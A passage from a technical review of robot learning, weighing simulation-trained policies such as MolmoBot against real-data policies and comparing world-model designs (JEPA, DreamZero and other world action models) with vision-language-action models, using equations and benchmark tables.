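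S-Mind would make a good test of whether spatial scores matter for robots, because its tuned and untuned versions have the same size and origin but very different scores. Researchers could train the same robot policy on top of the untuned model, the model tuned on questions, and S-Mind, using identical demonstrations, and count separately how often each robot went to the wrong place and how often it reached the right place but failed to grasp. If S-Mind's robot made both errors less often, a general model's spatial scores would be worth watching as an early sign of progress in robotics. If it only went to the wrong place less often, the scores would predict how well a robot finds an object, and the robot-data camp would be right that picking it up has to be learned some other way.

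## Transfer from simulation to real robots

A robot that can find a mug must still learn to pick it up, and the cheapest place to practise is a simulator. The sim-to-real gap is the drop in performance when a skill learned in simulation is used on a real robot. Measurements of the gap in 2026 ranged from one percentage point to more than fifty, depending on the robot and the task.

### How a simulator produces demonstrations

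*MolmoB0T* (Deshpande, Guru and colleagues, 2026) describes how the training data for Ai2's MolmoBot was made. The simulator stores the exact position and shape of everything, so a script can complete a task, such as putting an apple in a bowl, without cameras. The script starts with a list of ready-made grasps for the apple and discards any that would hit something or lie out of reach. It then moves the arm through fixed phases, from approaching the apple to letting go of it over the bowl. If the apple slips, the script tries again, up to three times, and the retries stay in the data so that the policy learns to recover.

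The team kept only successful runs, about 80% of attempts to pick things up and 25% of attempts to open drawers and cabinets. Making all 1.7 million runs, or 5,704 hours of robot experience, took less than three days on 100 graphics processors. At cloud prices, each hour of experience cost $2 to $5, so the whole collection cost less than $30,000.

The settings that domain randomisation changes between runs include the friction and inertia of objects and the cameras' field of view. MolmoBot's software also adds small errors to the script's movements, so that the data includes positions slightly off the ideal path. If $\xi$ stands for one combination of settings and $p$ for the range they come from, the aim is a policy $\pi$ with a high average success rate $S$:

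$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\left[S(\pi, \xi)\right]$$

Policies trained with little variation can fail even in simulation. On RoboDojo, whose demonstrations mostly show one standard scene, Chen found that π0.5's score on 12 tasks fell from 20.9 to 5.8 out of 100 when the lighting, background, clutter and objects changed.

### Contact, friction and cloth

Small errors in physics can matter more than large errors in appearance. A gripper with two fingers, each pressing with force $N$, can hold a mug of mass $m$ only if friction supports the mug's weight:

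$$2\mu N \ge mg$$

Suppose the mug has a mass of 300 grams and each finger presses with 4 newtons. The grip holds if the friction coefficient $\mu$ is at least 0.37. The mug stays in the grip in a simulation that sets $\mu$ to 0.40, but it falls on the real robot if the true value is 0.34. A similar error in the brightness of a simulated lamp would hardly matter.

Simulations often use wrong values for physical quantities such as friction and bounciness. *Real2Worlds2Real* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-6 Astra to build simulated copies of real scenes and to estimate these quantities from video. A simulator's default values were wrong by 119% on average, and values a language model supplied from general knowledge were wrong by 25%. Adjusting the values until the simulated motion matched the video reduced the error to 4%. Errors in shape can also prevent transfer. A rival tool rebuilt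 a set of gears without their teeth, so what the robot practised in simulation did not work on the real gears.

Cloth is harder still because it can bend anywhere, so the six numbers that describe a mug's position and orientation aren't enough to describe a towel. Gu and colleagues model cloth as a sheet of particles, and the simulator must compute how the sheet folds and where it touches the robot, the table and itself. MolmoBot's data doesn't include cloth, but Deshpande and colleagues hope that better physics engines or learned simulators will eventually handle it.

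### What the forecasts imply for policies without real data

This table gives the result each forecast implies for a policy whose only robot data is simulated. The entries are inferences from the arguments for each forecast.

| Task | Simulation | Robot-data | Multimodal-scaling | New-architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and balance | Transfers | Transfers | Transfers | Transfers |
| Picking up and placing solid objects | As good as real data | Works, but real data is better | Works if the policy starts from a strong VLM | Works in situations close to the training data |
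| Doors and drawers | As good as real data, with enough variety | Well behind real data | Finds the handle but may not pull it properly | Stalls on unfamiliar mechanisms |
| Tight fits and cloth | Improves as simulators improve | Fails without real recordings | Plans well but handles badly | Stalls however varied the practice |

The multimodal-scaling forecast also implies that a policy built on a strong VLM will gain little from training in more virtual rooms, because it can already recognise most of what is in them.

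### MolmoBot against policies trained on real data

Deshpande and colleagues tested MolmoBot on a Franka arm with a fixed base, in four rooms at two institutions. Each policy made 120 attempts to put one object in or on another, such as a pill bottle on a towel. π0.5 and its predecessor π0 were trained on more than 10,000 hours of real robot data, and then on DROID data, which was collected with the same arm set-up. The team also trained a policy with π0's design on the simulated data alone.

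| Room | MolmoBot | π0's design, simulated data | π0.5, real data | π0, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workroom | 90% | 60% | 27% | 3% |
| Kitchen | 70% | 53% | 63% | 20% |
| Bedroom | 87% | 23% | 10% | 0% |
| Office | 70% | 50% | 57% | 13% |
| All | 79.2% | 46.7% | 39.2% | 9.2% |

At face value, simulated data beat real data by two to one. MolmoBot's newer VLM could explain some of that lead, but not why the copy of π0's design did five times as well as π0 itself. But the copy's lead over π0.5 is within the margin of error.

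Camera placement is a bigger problem for the comparison. MolmoBot trained with cameras in random places, whereas most DROID recordings show the scene from over the robot's left or right shoulder. The team identified only one of the four rooms, the kitchen, as having a similar view, and there MolmoBot beat π0.5 by 21 successes to 19 out of 30. In the other three rooms, it won by 82% to 31%. The team's conclusion that its policies still comfortably beat the others with a shoulder camera holds in simulation, but on the real arm only a version of MolmoBot that used no earlier images was well ahead, with 26 successes. Repeating the tests in the other three rooms with a shoulder camera would show how much of the lead came from the viewpoint. Tolerance of any camera position is useful, but it is not evidence that simulated contact is accurate.

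The choice of task also favoured MolmoBot. All its data for this arm involved picking up or placing objects, while DROID covers 86 tasks. A fairer comparison would be with a policy fine-tuned only on real recordings of picking and placing. Even so, a policy trained without real robot data succeeded in about four out of five attempts to move solid objects, which is strong evidence that such tasks do not require real recordings.

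The result for doors was much weaker. A mobile robot with two arms made nine attempts to pull open three real doors. It grasped the handle four times and opened the door twice, a 22% success rate. The same policy opened 78% of doors in simulation. Hardware faults affected five of the nine attempts, including both successes, so the 22% is a poor estimate of the policy's ability. But the other four attempts had no hardware fault and still failed, because the robot's base hit something, its joints reached their limits or it missed the handle. Two of the doors had handles on the right, which were rare in the training data, so more varied data might help. The team knew of no general policy trained on real data for this robot, so the test can't show whether real data would have worked better. For drawers, cabinets and similar objects, the best policy succeeded only 25% of the time even in simulation.

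### Whether more varied worlds help

Deshpande and colleagues tested part of Ai2's hypothesis about variety by training policies only to pick things up and trying each one 30 times on the real arm. Success on the real arm improved as the number of demonstrations rose from 10,000 to 50,000. With 50,000 demonstrations, going from 10 types of object to 100 helped in simulation, but success on the real arm soon stopped rising. Adding more environments made little difference in simulation or on the real arm.

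This result fits the multimodal-scaling forecast better than the simulation forecast. The team suggests that the pretrained VLM can already handle unfamiliar objects and backgrounds, so the simulated data mainly needs to teach movement. However, each environment contained several rooms, so even the least varied training set may have been varied enough. Thirty trials could also easily fail to detect a gain of 15 points.

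Gu and colleagues started with much less variety and found that adding more did help. They spread 1,000 cup-stacking demonstrations over 10 to 1,000 simulated worlds. Success in 100 unseen scenes rose consistently with the number of worlds, even though the number of demonstrations per world fell from 100 to one. Lin and colleagues found the same advantage of variety over repetition in real rooms. The cup-stacking policy did not start from a VLM, which may be why it needed the variety. Gu's unseen scenes appear to have been simulated too, so the results don't show whether varied simulated worlds also prepare a policy for real scenes.

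### Where imitation stalled

In *FetchMan*, Rayyan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk up to a bowl and pick it up. In simulation, success rose from 40% with 5,000 demonstrations to 67% with 50,000, and was still 67% with 150,000. Tripling the data made little difference, although with 100 trials per figure, a gain of several points could have gone unnoticed.

The team blames the script that generated the demonstrations. The script switched from walking to reaching at a point it calculated from the simulator's exact measurements. The policy had only camera images and joint readings, which did not show exactly when to switch, so it often tried to grasp the bowl from too far away. More demonstrations from the same script could not supply the missing information.

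Reinforcement learning then raised success to 83%. The simulated robot made eight attempts from an identical starting state, with small random differences in its movements, and earned a reward $R_i$ of 1 for fetching the bowl or 0 for failing. Training weighted each attempt by how it compared with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. If two attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of $+1.73$ and each failure $-0.58$, so training makes the successful movements more likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the rewards are identical and don't show which movements were better. That may be why the method barely helped the policy trained on 5,000 demonstrations, which never got above 42%. Starting eight attempts from exactly the same state is easy in a simulator and almost impossible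 on a real robot, which gives simulation an advantage besides its lower price.

On the real humanoid, the policy succeeded in 17 of 30 attempts before reinforcement learning and 22 of 30 after it. The gain is about as large as the gain in simulation, but 30 attempts are too few to confirm it. The team did not use the real robot to test the policies trained on smaller datasets, so the plateau has been observed only in simulation. The plateau also gives the new-architecture forecast little support, because the same network improved once the training signal changed.

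### Walking and handling

Simulation is already the standard way to train humanoids to walk. Rayyan and colleagues explain that walking involves little contact except between the feet and the floor, and that a walking policy needs few sensor readings. Handling objects also involves camera input, varied shapes and contacts that are harder to model.

Figure's whole-body controller shows the same division. It takes in joint positions and the motion of the robot's body, but no images, and sends commands to the motors 1,000 times a second. It replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. It practiced only in simulation, but did so by imitating more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion, so simulation did not replace every kind of real data. A separate network, which uses cameras and touch sensors, controls how the robot handles objects. The controller's success is good evidence for the simulation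 forecast about balance, but little evidence about grasping.

*RESET* (2026) refined control programs in simulation and ran them unchanged on four real robots. Scores for the three fixed-base robots were one to six percentage points lower than in simulation, while the score for the Unitree G1, a humanoid, fell from 84% to 33%. Humanoids can evidently learn to walk in simulation long before they can learn to use their hands reliably.

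### The exchange rate between simulated and real hours

The most decisive measurement for the simulation forecast would be an exchange rate. For a type of task $k$ and a target success rate $s$ on a real robot, it is

$$E_k(s) = \frac{H_k^{\text{sim}}(s)}{H_k^{\text{real}}(s)}$$

$H_k^{\text{sim}}$ and $H_k^{\text{real}}$ are the hours of simulated and real data that a policy needs to reach the target. A rate of 10 means that ten simulated hours are as useful as one real hour. If real data cost $50 an hour and simulated data cost $5, simulation would be cheaper at any rate below 10. The simulation forecast implies that the rate stays below this break-even point for most household tasks, even at high success rates. The robot-data forecast implies that the rate rises steeply for tasks involving cloth or tight fits, and perhaps for every task as the target approaches 99%.

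Nobody appears to have measured this rate across types of task. Dividing MolmoBot's 5,704 simulated hours by the 10,000 or more real hours used to train π0.5 would be misleading, because π0.5 also learned many other skills.

*AutoRSR* (2026) comes closest to a proper measurement. Researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on up to 150 real demonstrations or up to 1,000 simulated ones, then tested it on a real robot. Success with 1,000 simulated demonstrations was within ten points of success with 150 real ones, which suggests that about seven simulated demonstrations can replace one real one, with slightly lower success. But each task had only 15 trials, and the software generated the simulated demonstrations from real ones, so some real demonstrations were still needed.

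Gu and colleagues found simulated data at least about as useful as real data for improving a policy that already partly worked. They trained policies on 60 real demonstrations, then refined them with equal amounts of either real or simulated practice. The five tasks included inserting a peg, tightening a bottle cap and wiping a table with a tissue. Average success on the real robot was 53% before refinement, 85% after real practice and 91% after simulated practice. The simulated result depended on an accurate copy of the scene, since practice in copies made by two rival tools raised success to only 65% and 60%. The tissue task, the only one with soft material, had the lowest final success rate, at 70%.

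Other results give only part of the calculation. In *V-CAGE* (2026), adding 250 simulated demonstrations to ten real ones raised real success from 4 out of 20 to 11 out of 20. No policy was trained on more than ten real demonstrations, so we can't tell how many real ones the simulated ones were worth. *Zero-HLM* (2026) reports that, for three humanoid tasks, collecting 50 successful demonstrations was on average only 1.8 times as fast in simulation as by remote control, partly because about two-thirds or more of the simulated attempts failed. Simulated data is therefore not always as quick to collect as MolmoBot's.

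A proper measurement is feasible. Four types of task, two sources of data and three amounts of each would require 24 policies. At 200 trials per policy, that is 4,800 runs on real robots, less than a third of the number Lin and colleagues carried out.

### How well simulated benchmarks predict real results

Many of the scores that people cite in this dispute come from simulated tests, which are useful only if they predict what real robots do. The robotics company X Square Robot checked this for its own benchmark in *X2Real Technical Report* (2026). It rebuilt eight real tasks in simulation and ran one policy, trained only on real data, in both settings. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.84 for partial progress and 0.74 for success. Because there were only eight tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the success correlation is wide, from about 0.07 to 0.95.

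The correlation for success was 0.96 on the five easier tasks, but the simulator predicted success poorly on the three that needed precision. The robot put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real attempts and in none of the simulated ones. Behaviour could differ even when the success rates were similar. The real robot picked up a spoon on the first try, while the simulated one took about ten tries. All these correlations compare tasks for a single policy, so they show whether the simulator can predict which tasks are hard, but not which of two policies is better.

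*F4R* (2026) reports a similar correlation, 0.76, for 24 policies trained on different amounts of real data for eight tasks. With more training data, success at hanging up a cup rose from 10% to 80% on the real robot but only from 0% to 20% in simulation. The simulated results correctly reflected the benefit of more data but greatly understated how well the robot could do the task. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), by contrast, every policy's success rate was higher in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. One reason was that the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and moved when the robot touched it.

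High agreement between simulated and real outcomes can also be largely due to chance. *RESET* reports that simulated and real attempts had the same outcome 95% of the time on one robot and 90% on another. The first robot succeeded on nearly every attempt in both settings, so chance alone would produce about 89% agreement. The second robot's 90% is the stronger result because it failed more often, which lowers the agreement expected by chance to about 66%.

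RoboDojo is less useful for predicting real performance, because Chen's team deliberately did not match its 42 simulated tasks to its 18 real ones. The team also trained the policies on simulated demonstrations for the simulated tasks and on real demonstrations for the real ones, so comparing the two sets of scores does not measure transfer. Of the ten policies tested in both settings, π0.5 came first in each, but InternVLA-A1 came eighth in simulation and second on real robots. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.58. Expert human operators succeeded 76% of the time in simulation and every time on the real robots. The tasks and controls differed between the two settings, but this gap suggests that low simulated scores partly reflect how hard it is to control a simulated robot.

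Simulation can also hide how much engineering choices matter. Deshpande and colleagues compared policies that output target joint positions with policies that output changes in position. Both did about equally well in simulation, but target positions worked much better on the real arm. Rayyan and colleagues found the reverse on their humanoid, where a policy using target positions succeeded in 45% of simulated attempts and none of ten real ones. Zhang and colleagues found that Astra led the best trained policy on RoboDojo by about three points, but they measured this in simulation, so it is weak evidence about which of the two would do better in a real kitchen.

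## Video prediction and other new architectures tested against standard models

A simulator predicts what an action will do using rules that programmers wrote. Supporters of the new-architecture forecast want robots to learn to make these predictions themselves. Researchers have tested two main designs, LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) and the world action model (WAM).

Most WAMs build on a video generator trained on web video, so the multimodal-scaling camp could also count their successes as evidence for its forecast. LeCun rejects generating pixels, so evidence for his view would have to come from a JEPA doing better than a WAM.

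### How a JEPA learns and plans

A JEPA has two parts. An encoder $E$ turns a camera image $x$ into a list of numbers that describes it. A predictor $P$ takes that description and an action $a$, and predicts the description of the next image, $y$. Training adjusts both parts to shrink the error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \lVert P(E(x), a) - E(y) \rVert^2$$

Most video comes without recorded actions, but developers can still use it by hiding parts of a clip and training a model to predict the description of the whole clip from what is left. According to LeCun, V-JEPA 2, a 2025 model, learned this way from a million hours of unlabelled video.

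The encoder produces both the predictor's input and its target. If it gives every image the same description, the predictor can repeat that description and the error falls to zero. Researchers call this collapse. A collapsed model cannot distinguish an upright mug from a broken one. Pixel prediction avoids the problem because its target comes from the camera rather than the encoder.

LeCun's slides list two remedies. In distillation, which V-JEPA uses, a second encoder supplies the targets. It is a slowly updated copy of the first, and the prediction error does not adjust it directly, so training cannot simply make the targets easier. The other remedy adds a penalty $R$ for descriptions that carry little information:

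$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda R$$

One such penalty, SIGReg, pushes the descriptions' values along each of many directions towards the same bell curve. If the encoder gives every input the same description, the values have no spread in any direction, so the penalty is high. LeWorldModel, a JEPA from 2026, trains with SIGReg. Neither remedy guarantees that the encoder keeps what a robot needs. The encoder might describe the furniture in detail and leave out the thin rim of a bowl.

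To plan, the robot encodes its present view as $s_0$ and a picture of the desired result as $s_{\text{goal}}$. It then searches for the actions whose predicted outcome comes closest to the goal:

$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_H}\; \lVert s_H - s_{\text{goal}} \rVert + \sum_{t=1}^{H} G(s_t), \qquad s_t = P(s_{t-1}, a_t)$$

$G$ is a penalty that LeCun calls a guardrail, and it could apply to hitting the lamp. The search might try random sequences of movements, keep the best and try variations on them. The robot then makes the first movement, looks again and replans.

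Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) write in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* that V-JEPA 2 could plan manipulation tasks zero-shot after further training on 62 hours of robot data. That is far less than the 10,000 hours used to train π0. But the method needs a goal that the encoder can represent, such as a photograph of the result, and a person who wants the living room tidied will seldom have one. Long tasks also make the search much larger. LeCun's proposed solution is a hierarchy of predictors, which he presents as a long-term vision. For a trip from his New York office to Paris, the top level would plan to reach the airport, and lower levels would work out how to get down to the street and find a taxi.

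### How a WAM predicts video and movement together

WAMs usually learn by removing noise. Training starts with a recording $y$, which may be the robot's next movements or the next few video frames in compressed form, and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$y_t = (1-t)\,y + t\,\epsilon$$

At $t=0$ the recording is clean, and at $t=1$ only noise is left. The network $f$ receives the mixture, the current view $o$ and the instruction $\ell$, and learns the direction that leads from the recording to the noise:

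$$\mathcal{L}(y) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(y_t, t, o, \ell) - (\epsilon - y) \rVert^2$$

The complete objective adds the error for movements to the error for video:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}(\text{movements}) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}(\text{video})$$

When the robot is working, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps to produce movements and a short video of their effects. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives researchers a useful control, a policy that learns only to copy.

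Some world action models generate the video first and then infer which movements would connect its frames. Ye and colleagues' model, DreamZero, generates the video and movements together in batches of 1.6 seconds. After each batch, it replaces the generated frames with real camera frames so errors in the video do not build up.

### What the forecasts imply about prediction

If the new-architecture forecast is right, a model that learns to predict should do at least one of the following when compared with a standard policy at equal data and computing power: learn from fewer demonstrations, transfer further to new rooms and tasks, or keep improving where the standard policy levels off. LeCun's version also implies that predicting abstract representations will work better than predicting pixels.

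The multimodal-scaling forecast implies that WAMs will improve as their video generators grow. The robot-data forecast is consistent with video prediction performing better at first, as long as its advantage shrinks when policies learn from more recorded actions. These predictions are inferences from the camps' arguments.

### DreamZero's lead over standard policies

Ye and colleagues recorded about 500 hours of a wheeled, two-armed AgiBot robot under remote control in 22 places, including homes, shops and offices. They avoided repeating tasks. They trained DreamZero on the recordings and also used them to train two vision-language-action models (VLAs), π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, which had already learned from thousands of hours of other robot data.

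The test used new places and objects. Each model made 80 attempts at ten tasks that were not in the recordings, such as ironing and untying shoelaces. DreamZero completed 39.5% of the work on average, and the better vision-language-action model completed 16.3%. On ten familiar types of task, the figures were 62.2% and 27.4%.

The lead was smaller on a single Franka arm, where DreamZero was trained only on the public DROID dataset. It made 49% progress on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 33% for π0.5 and 31% for GR00T. In 40 attempts each, DreamZero succeeded completely nine times, π0.5 three times and GR00T five times, though the difference between nine and five could easily be due to chance.

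The team also trained VLAs of about the same size as DreamZero on the 500 hours, without any earlier robot training. On easy pick-and-place tasks DreamZero scored 50% and the VLAs scored zero, often hovering beside the object without touching it. The zero may mean that VLAs cannot learn from such varied recordings, which is how Ye and colleagues interpret it, or that this training recipe did not suit them.

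The 5-billion-parameter version of DreamZero scored 21%, less than the 14-billion-parameter version. The multimodal-scaling forecast implies this kind of gain from a larger general video model. Most of DreamZero's failures also began with a faulty video, which the robot's arms then followed.

DreamZero can learn from video without movement labels. Its progress on nine of the unfamiliar tasks rose from 38% to 54% with 12 minutes of video of people doing them, and to 55% with 20 minutes of video of another robot instead. Both gains are uncertain because the standard errors are 8 to 10 points.

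Some of the team have since founded a company, Dream Labs. Its October announcement, *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026), presents a WAM meant to control two-armed robots it has never encountered, on tasks nobody has shown it. The company chose which clips to show, so they are weak evidence of how often the model succeeds.

### Training to predict, or imagining while working

DreamZero differs from a VLA in its web pretraining, its training on robot video, and what it computes while the robot works. In *Fast-WAM*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) separated the last two differences by building WAMs that predicted the future before acting, one that learned to predict video but skipped that step when acting, and one trained without video prediction.

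On RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, the two versions that imagined future video succeeded 90.6% and 91.3% of the time. The version that skipped doing so succeeded 91.8% of the time, and the version without video training 83.8%. On a real robot folding towels, removing the video training cut success to 10%, a far larger change than any difference between the other versions. Yuan and colleagues concluded that video prediction may help mainly by improving what the network learns in training.

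However, more than 90% of the RoboTwin demonstrations came from randomised scenes, so even the randomised test resembled the training data. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison under less familiar conditions. On LIBERO's standard tasks, the imagining version again led by less than a point. The table shows the results on harder tests, where "new tasks" means a group of LIBERO tasks left out of the movement training.

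| Test | No imagining | Full imagining | One pass over noise | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed scenes (LIBERO-Plus) | 53.8% | 67.7% | 79.5% | 84.4% |
| Ten demonstrations per task | 88.5% | 97.0% | 97.2% | 91.5% |
| New tasks | 2.1% | 6.3% | 10.1% | 9.4% |
| New tasks, after video of them | 5.9% | 69.9% | 73.6% | Cannot use the video |

Only π0.5 had large-scale robot pretraining. Skipping the imagining step reduced performance slightly in familiar conditions and greatly elsewhere. *iWAM* (2026), published in November, also found that Yuan's design falls well behind on unseen tasks and in unseen surroundings.

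The bottom row is impressive, but the model had already watched video of the new tasks and lacked only the movements. When it had neither video nor movements, even the best design succeeded only about one time in ten. Learning from video alone would still be valuable, because video is far cheaper to collect than robot demonstrations.

The network normally cleans up the imagined frames in ten steps. For the third column, Zhou and colleagues stopped after the first step, when the future frames were still pure noise, and surprisingly kept almost all of the benefit. The network seems to form a rough representation of those frames before it can generate them, and the part that controls the arm uses this representation. The design in the table is also trained on pure noise. It takes 75 milliseconds per batch of movements, compared with 287 when the frames are fully generated.

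Pretraining also matters. When the team replaced the noise with blank or newly learned placeholders, which were not in the video generator's training, success on new tasks after video training fell from 97% to about 10% on one group of LIBERO tasks. The best current answer is therefore that video training accounts for most of the gain on familiar tasks, while in unfamiliar conditions the robot also has to start generating the predicted video, though it need not finish. Neither experiment measures how much the web pretraining contributes, because Yuan and Zhou both started every version from a pretrained video generator.

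A single pass over noise helped much less in another study, *Foresight Without Seeing* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), where it raised success on LIBERO-Plus from 53.6% to 58.5%. Success reached 76.7% when the researchers also trained the network to match a compact code for what changed between the present and the future. This is closer to LeCun's idea of keeping the change that matters and dropping the rest, although the underlying network was still a video generator.

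In *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly altered the imagined future. Adding strong noise to it changed the robot's movements by less than 1%, but swapping the order of its two parts cut success on LIBERO-Plus by 24 to 32 percentage points. They infer that policies rely on the order of events and hardly at all on their exact appearance, which supports LeCun's complaint that predicting pixel detail is wasted effort. However, the swap may exaggerate the importance of order, because the network had never trained on a future in the wrong order and could have failed just because the input was unfamiliar.

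### Prediction against copying at equal data

A fair test of prediction compares two matched policies, only one of which learns to predict, under changes that neither saw in training. Tang and colleagues ran a test close to this on LIBERO-Plus. A policy trained only to copy movements succeeded 78.0% of the time. The success rate rose to 81.2% when training included video prediction, and to 83.2% when the last fifth of training also taught the link between movements and images.

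The gain counts in favour of prediction but is much smaller than DreamZero's lead. Video prediction improved success by 13 points when the camera had moved, but did not help when the objects or the robot started in different positions. If prediction had taught the policy how actions affect objects, one would expect it to help when the objects were rearranged. On familiar tasks in a different benchmark, RoboCasa-GR1, the policy that only copied did best.

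Tang and colleagues also compared predictions on real DROID recordings, where training on video cut the mean squared error in predicted movements by 9%. No robot carried out the movements, so the result is only weak evidence about grasping.

Comparisons of finished systems have produced mixed results. *OpenWAM* (2026) finds no substantial overall gap between WAMs and VLAs. In its tests, WAMs fit familiar tasks better while VLAs generalise better, the reverse of what Tang and colleagues found when they changed only the training objective. According to Tang and colleagues' summary, *Do World Action Models Generalize Better Than VLAs?* (2026) finds that WAMs are generally more robust to changes in noise, lighting and layout, but are slower and vulnerable to geometric changes.

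Differences in pretraining could produce all of these patterns. *OpenWAM* concludes that enough varied data can make up for either design's weakness. On LIBERO-Plus, *Faster-WAM* (2026) lists 85.7% for π0.5 and 69.5% for LingBot-VA, a WAM that also had robot pretraining. The scores for individual kinds of change also need care, because *Faster-WAM* and Zhou and colleagues print the same seven scores for LingBot-VA but assign six of them to different kinds of change.

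The evidence is a little better that video prediction lets a model learn from fewer demonstrations. With five demonstrations per LIBERO task, Zhou's fully imagining WAM succeeded 91.5% of the time, compared with 87.5% for π0.5, even though π0.5 had the advantage of robot pretraining. With ten per task on RoboTwin, the two were about level, at 35.0% and 33.9%. The WAM is large and uses extra compute to imagine, so these comparisons are not at equal compute.

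### Searching through imagined futures

A WAM that outputs movements directly lacks the step in LeCun's proposal where the robot compares possible actions before choosing one. *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) tested that step. Gemini 3.0 Flash, a general model, proposes where the gripper should go. A video world model then predicts what would happen, and Gemini uses the prediction to correct the plan. If the predicted video shows a can hitting the rim of the basket, for example, Gemini raises the gripper. The system then simulates several nearby positions and carries out the most promising one.

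The most useful comparison is with the same planner working without imagination.

| Test | π0.5 | Planner without imagination | Planner with imagination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two familiar tasks in a row | 9.6% | 42.0% | 72.0% |
| Rearranged objects | 1.7% | 37.7% | 82.0% |
| New tasks in simulation | 10.0% | 40.0% | 78.0% |
| New tasks on a real arm | 0% | 10.0% | 65.0% |

On the real arm, this means 26 successes out of 40 instead of 4, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the two tasks were very similar, since both involved putting a can in a basket.

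The world model had trained on ten failed attempts to place one of the cans. An imitator gains little from copying failures, but a failed attempt still shows how a can moves when the gripper pushes it. Zhang and colleagues show this mathematically for a simplified world with finitely many states, shared physics and $|\mathcal{C}|$ tasks. After $K$ training episodes, the planner's shortfall from the best possible result shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{K}$, however many tasks there are. The imitator's worst-case shortfall shrinks as $|\mathcal{C}|/K$, because each demonstration provides information about only one task. Planning therefore does better when there are enough tasks, provided that something can judge success on an unfamiliar task, as Gemini does in this system.

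How the system searches matters as much as having a world model. Three rival methods used predictions to improve on moves proposed by a trained policy, and none averaged more than 20% on any test. A fourth received perfect predictions from the simulator and tried 16 candidates at a time, but it succeeded only 50% of the time with rearranged objects. Using Gemini to identify what was wrong with one imagined attempt helped more than drawing many random samples.

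These results are the strongest support so far for LeCun's claim that new situations call for a search through predicted consequences. They support his preferred architecture less, because the world model generates video and a general vision-language model does the reasoning. The multimodal-scaling camp could reasonably count the system as an example of its own approach. The system is also slow, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

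### Abstract descriptions and impossible events

Few experiments compare JEPA descriptions with pixels under matched conditions. Kadam and Parsa's LeWAM, a 2026 WAM, replaces the video generator with JEPA descriptions. It scored 92.3% on RoboTwin with 0.4 billion trainable parameters, about the same score as Yuan's model with 6 billion. If the two followed the same protocol, abstract prediction performed equally well with far fewer trainable parameters. But Yuan's model did worse when Zhou and colleagues tried it on less familiar tests, so a high RoboTwin score may not mean that a model will do well elsewhere.

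Tang and colleagues compared eight ways of describing images. Methods that describe several frames together, including V-JEPA 2.1, did better on familiar tasks, while those that describe each frame separately did better when conditions changed. The second group included both DINOv3, which LeCun's team also counts among its joint-embedding methods, and a compressor built to reproduce pixels. The results therefore did not split by whether a method predicts abstract features or pixels.

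Another way to test a world model is to show it something impossible. LeCun cites a 2025 paper by Garrido and colleagues on intuitive physics as evidence that V-JEPA has "some level of common sense". In a typical test of this kind, a ball rolls behind a screen and either comes out the other side or vanishes. The model's surprise is the gap between the description it predicted and the one that followed:

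$$\text{surprise} = \lVert \hat{s}_{t+1} - E(x_{t+1}) \rVert$$

Each test pairs a physically possible clip with an impossible one. A model passes if its prediction error is higher on the impossible clip, so guessing scores 50%. If LeCun is right that models learn physics better by predicting abstract representations than by predicting pixels, a JEPA should pass more often than a pixel predictor trained on the same video. Comparisons with chatbots are less direct because chatbots answer in words. People should take the same test, since some violations are hard for anyone to see.

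A high score would show that the model has learned some regularities of the physical world, such as that objects persist, but not that it can choose an action. For example, a robot may detect that a mug's fall was unexpected and still be unable to work out which push would have kept the mug upright.

### Whether prediction is a crutch

Generalist thinks much of the enthusiasm for these designs will pass. It objects to vision-language training and, for the same reason, to pretraining on video, which it calls "another crutch" for developers who are short of robot data. It sees growing evidence that training from scratch always works better, given enough data and computing power.

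The towel-folding results fit this view. Video prediction helped enormously without robot pretraining, but the best policy overall was the pretrained π0.5. If video prediction only makes up for missing action data, one would expect it to help most when that data is scarce and to fall behind when it is plentiful.

Defenders of video prediction can reply that the shortage of recordings with movement labels may last. Recordings of people working will probably remain cheaper without these labels, and a WAM can learn from both kinds. *ZimaBlue* (2026) trained one on increasing amounts of first-person video of people and robots. Its success on unfamiliar real-robot tasks rose from 46.1% without the video stage to 66.9% with 60,000 hours and 77.8% with 120,000. Doubling the hours cut failures by a third, so there is no sign of a plateau yet.

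*ZimaBlue* also reports that a VLA trained on 100,000 hours of real robot data beat the WAM overall on the simulated benchmark RoboCasa365, a result that might favor Generalist's view. Neither result settles whether the benefit of video prediction fades as robot data increases. Testing that would require training matched policies, with and without the video objective, on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 hours of recorded action. If the performance gap between them closed as the hours increased, Generalist would be right about video prediction as a source of training. If the gap remained, the policies would be learning something from prediction that they did not learn from the extra recordings.

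Generalist's argument is about where a model's knowledge should come from, not whether a robot should predict before it acts. The company says it has spent over a year combining ideas from VLAs and world models. A model trained from scratch on Generalist's recordings could still search through the predicted outcomes of possible actions, and LeCun would have more reason to welcome that than another model built on a pretrained video generator.

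## Precision, touch and reliability over long runs

A robot's chance of finishing a long job without a failure falls with each added step, whether it plans with a world model or copies demonstrations. If each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, the robot has about an 82% chance ($0.99^{20}$) of completing 20 steps and a 37% chance of completing 100. To complete 100 steps nine times in ten, it must fail no more than about once in 950 steps.

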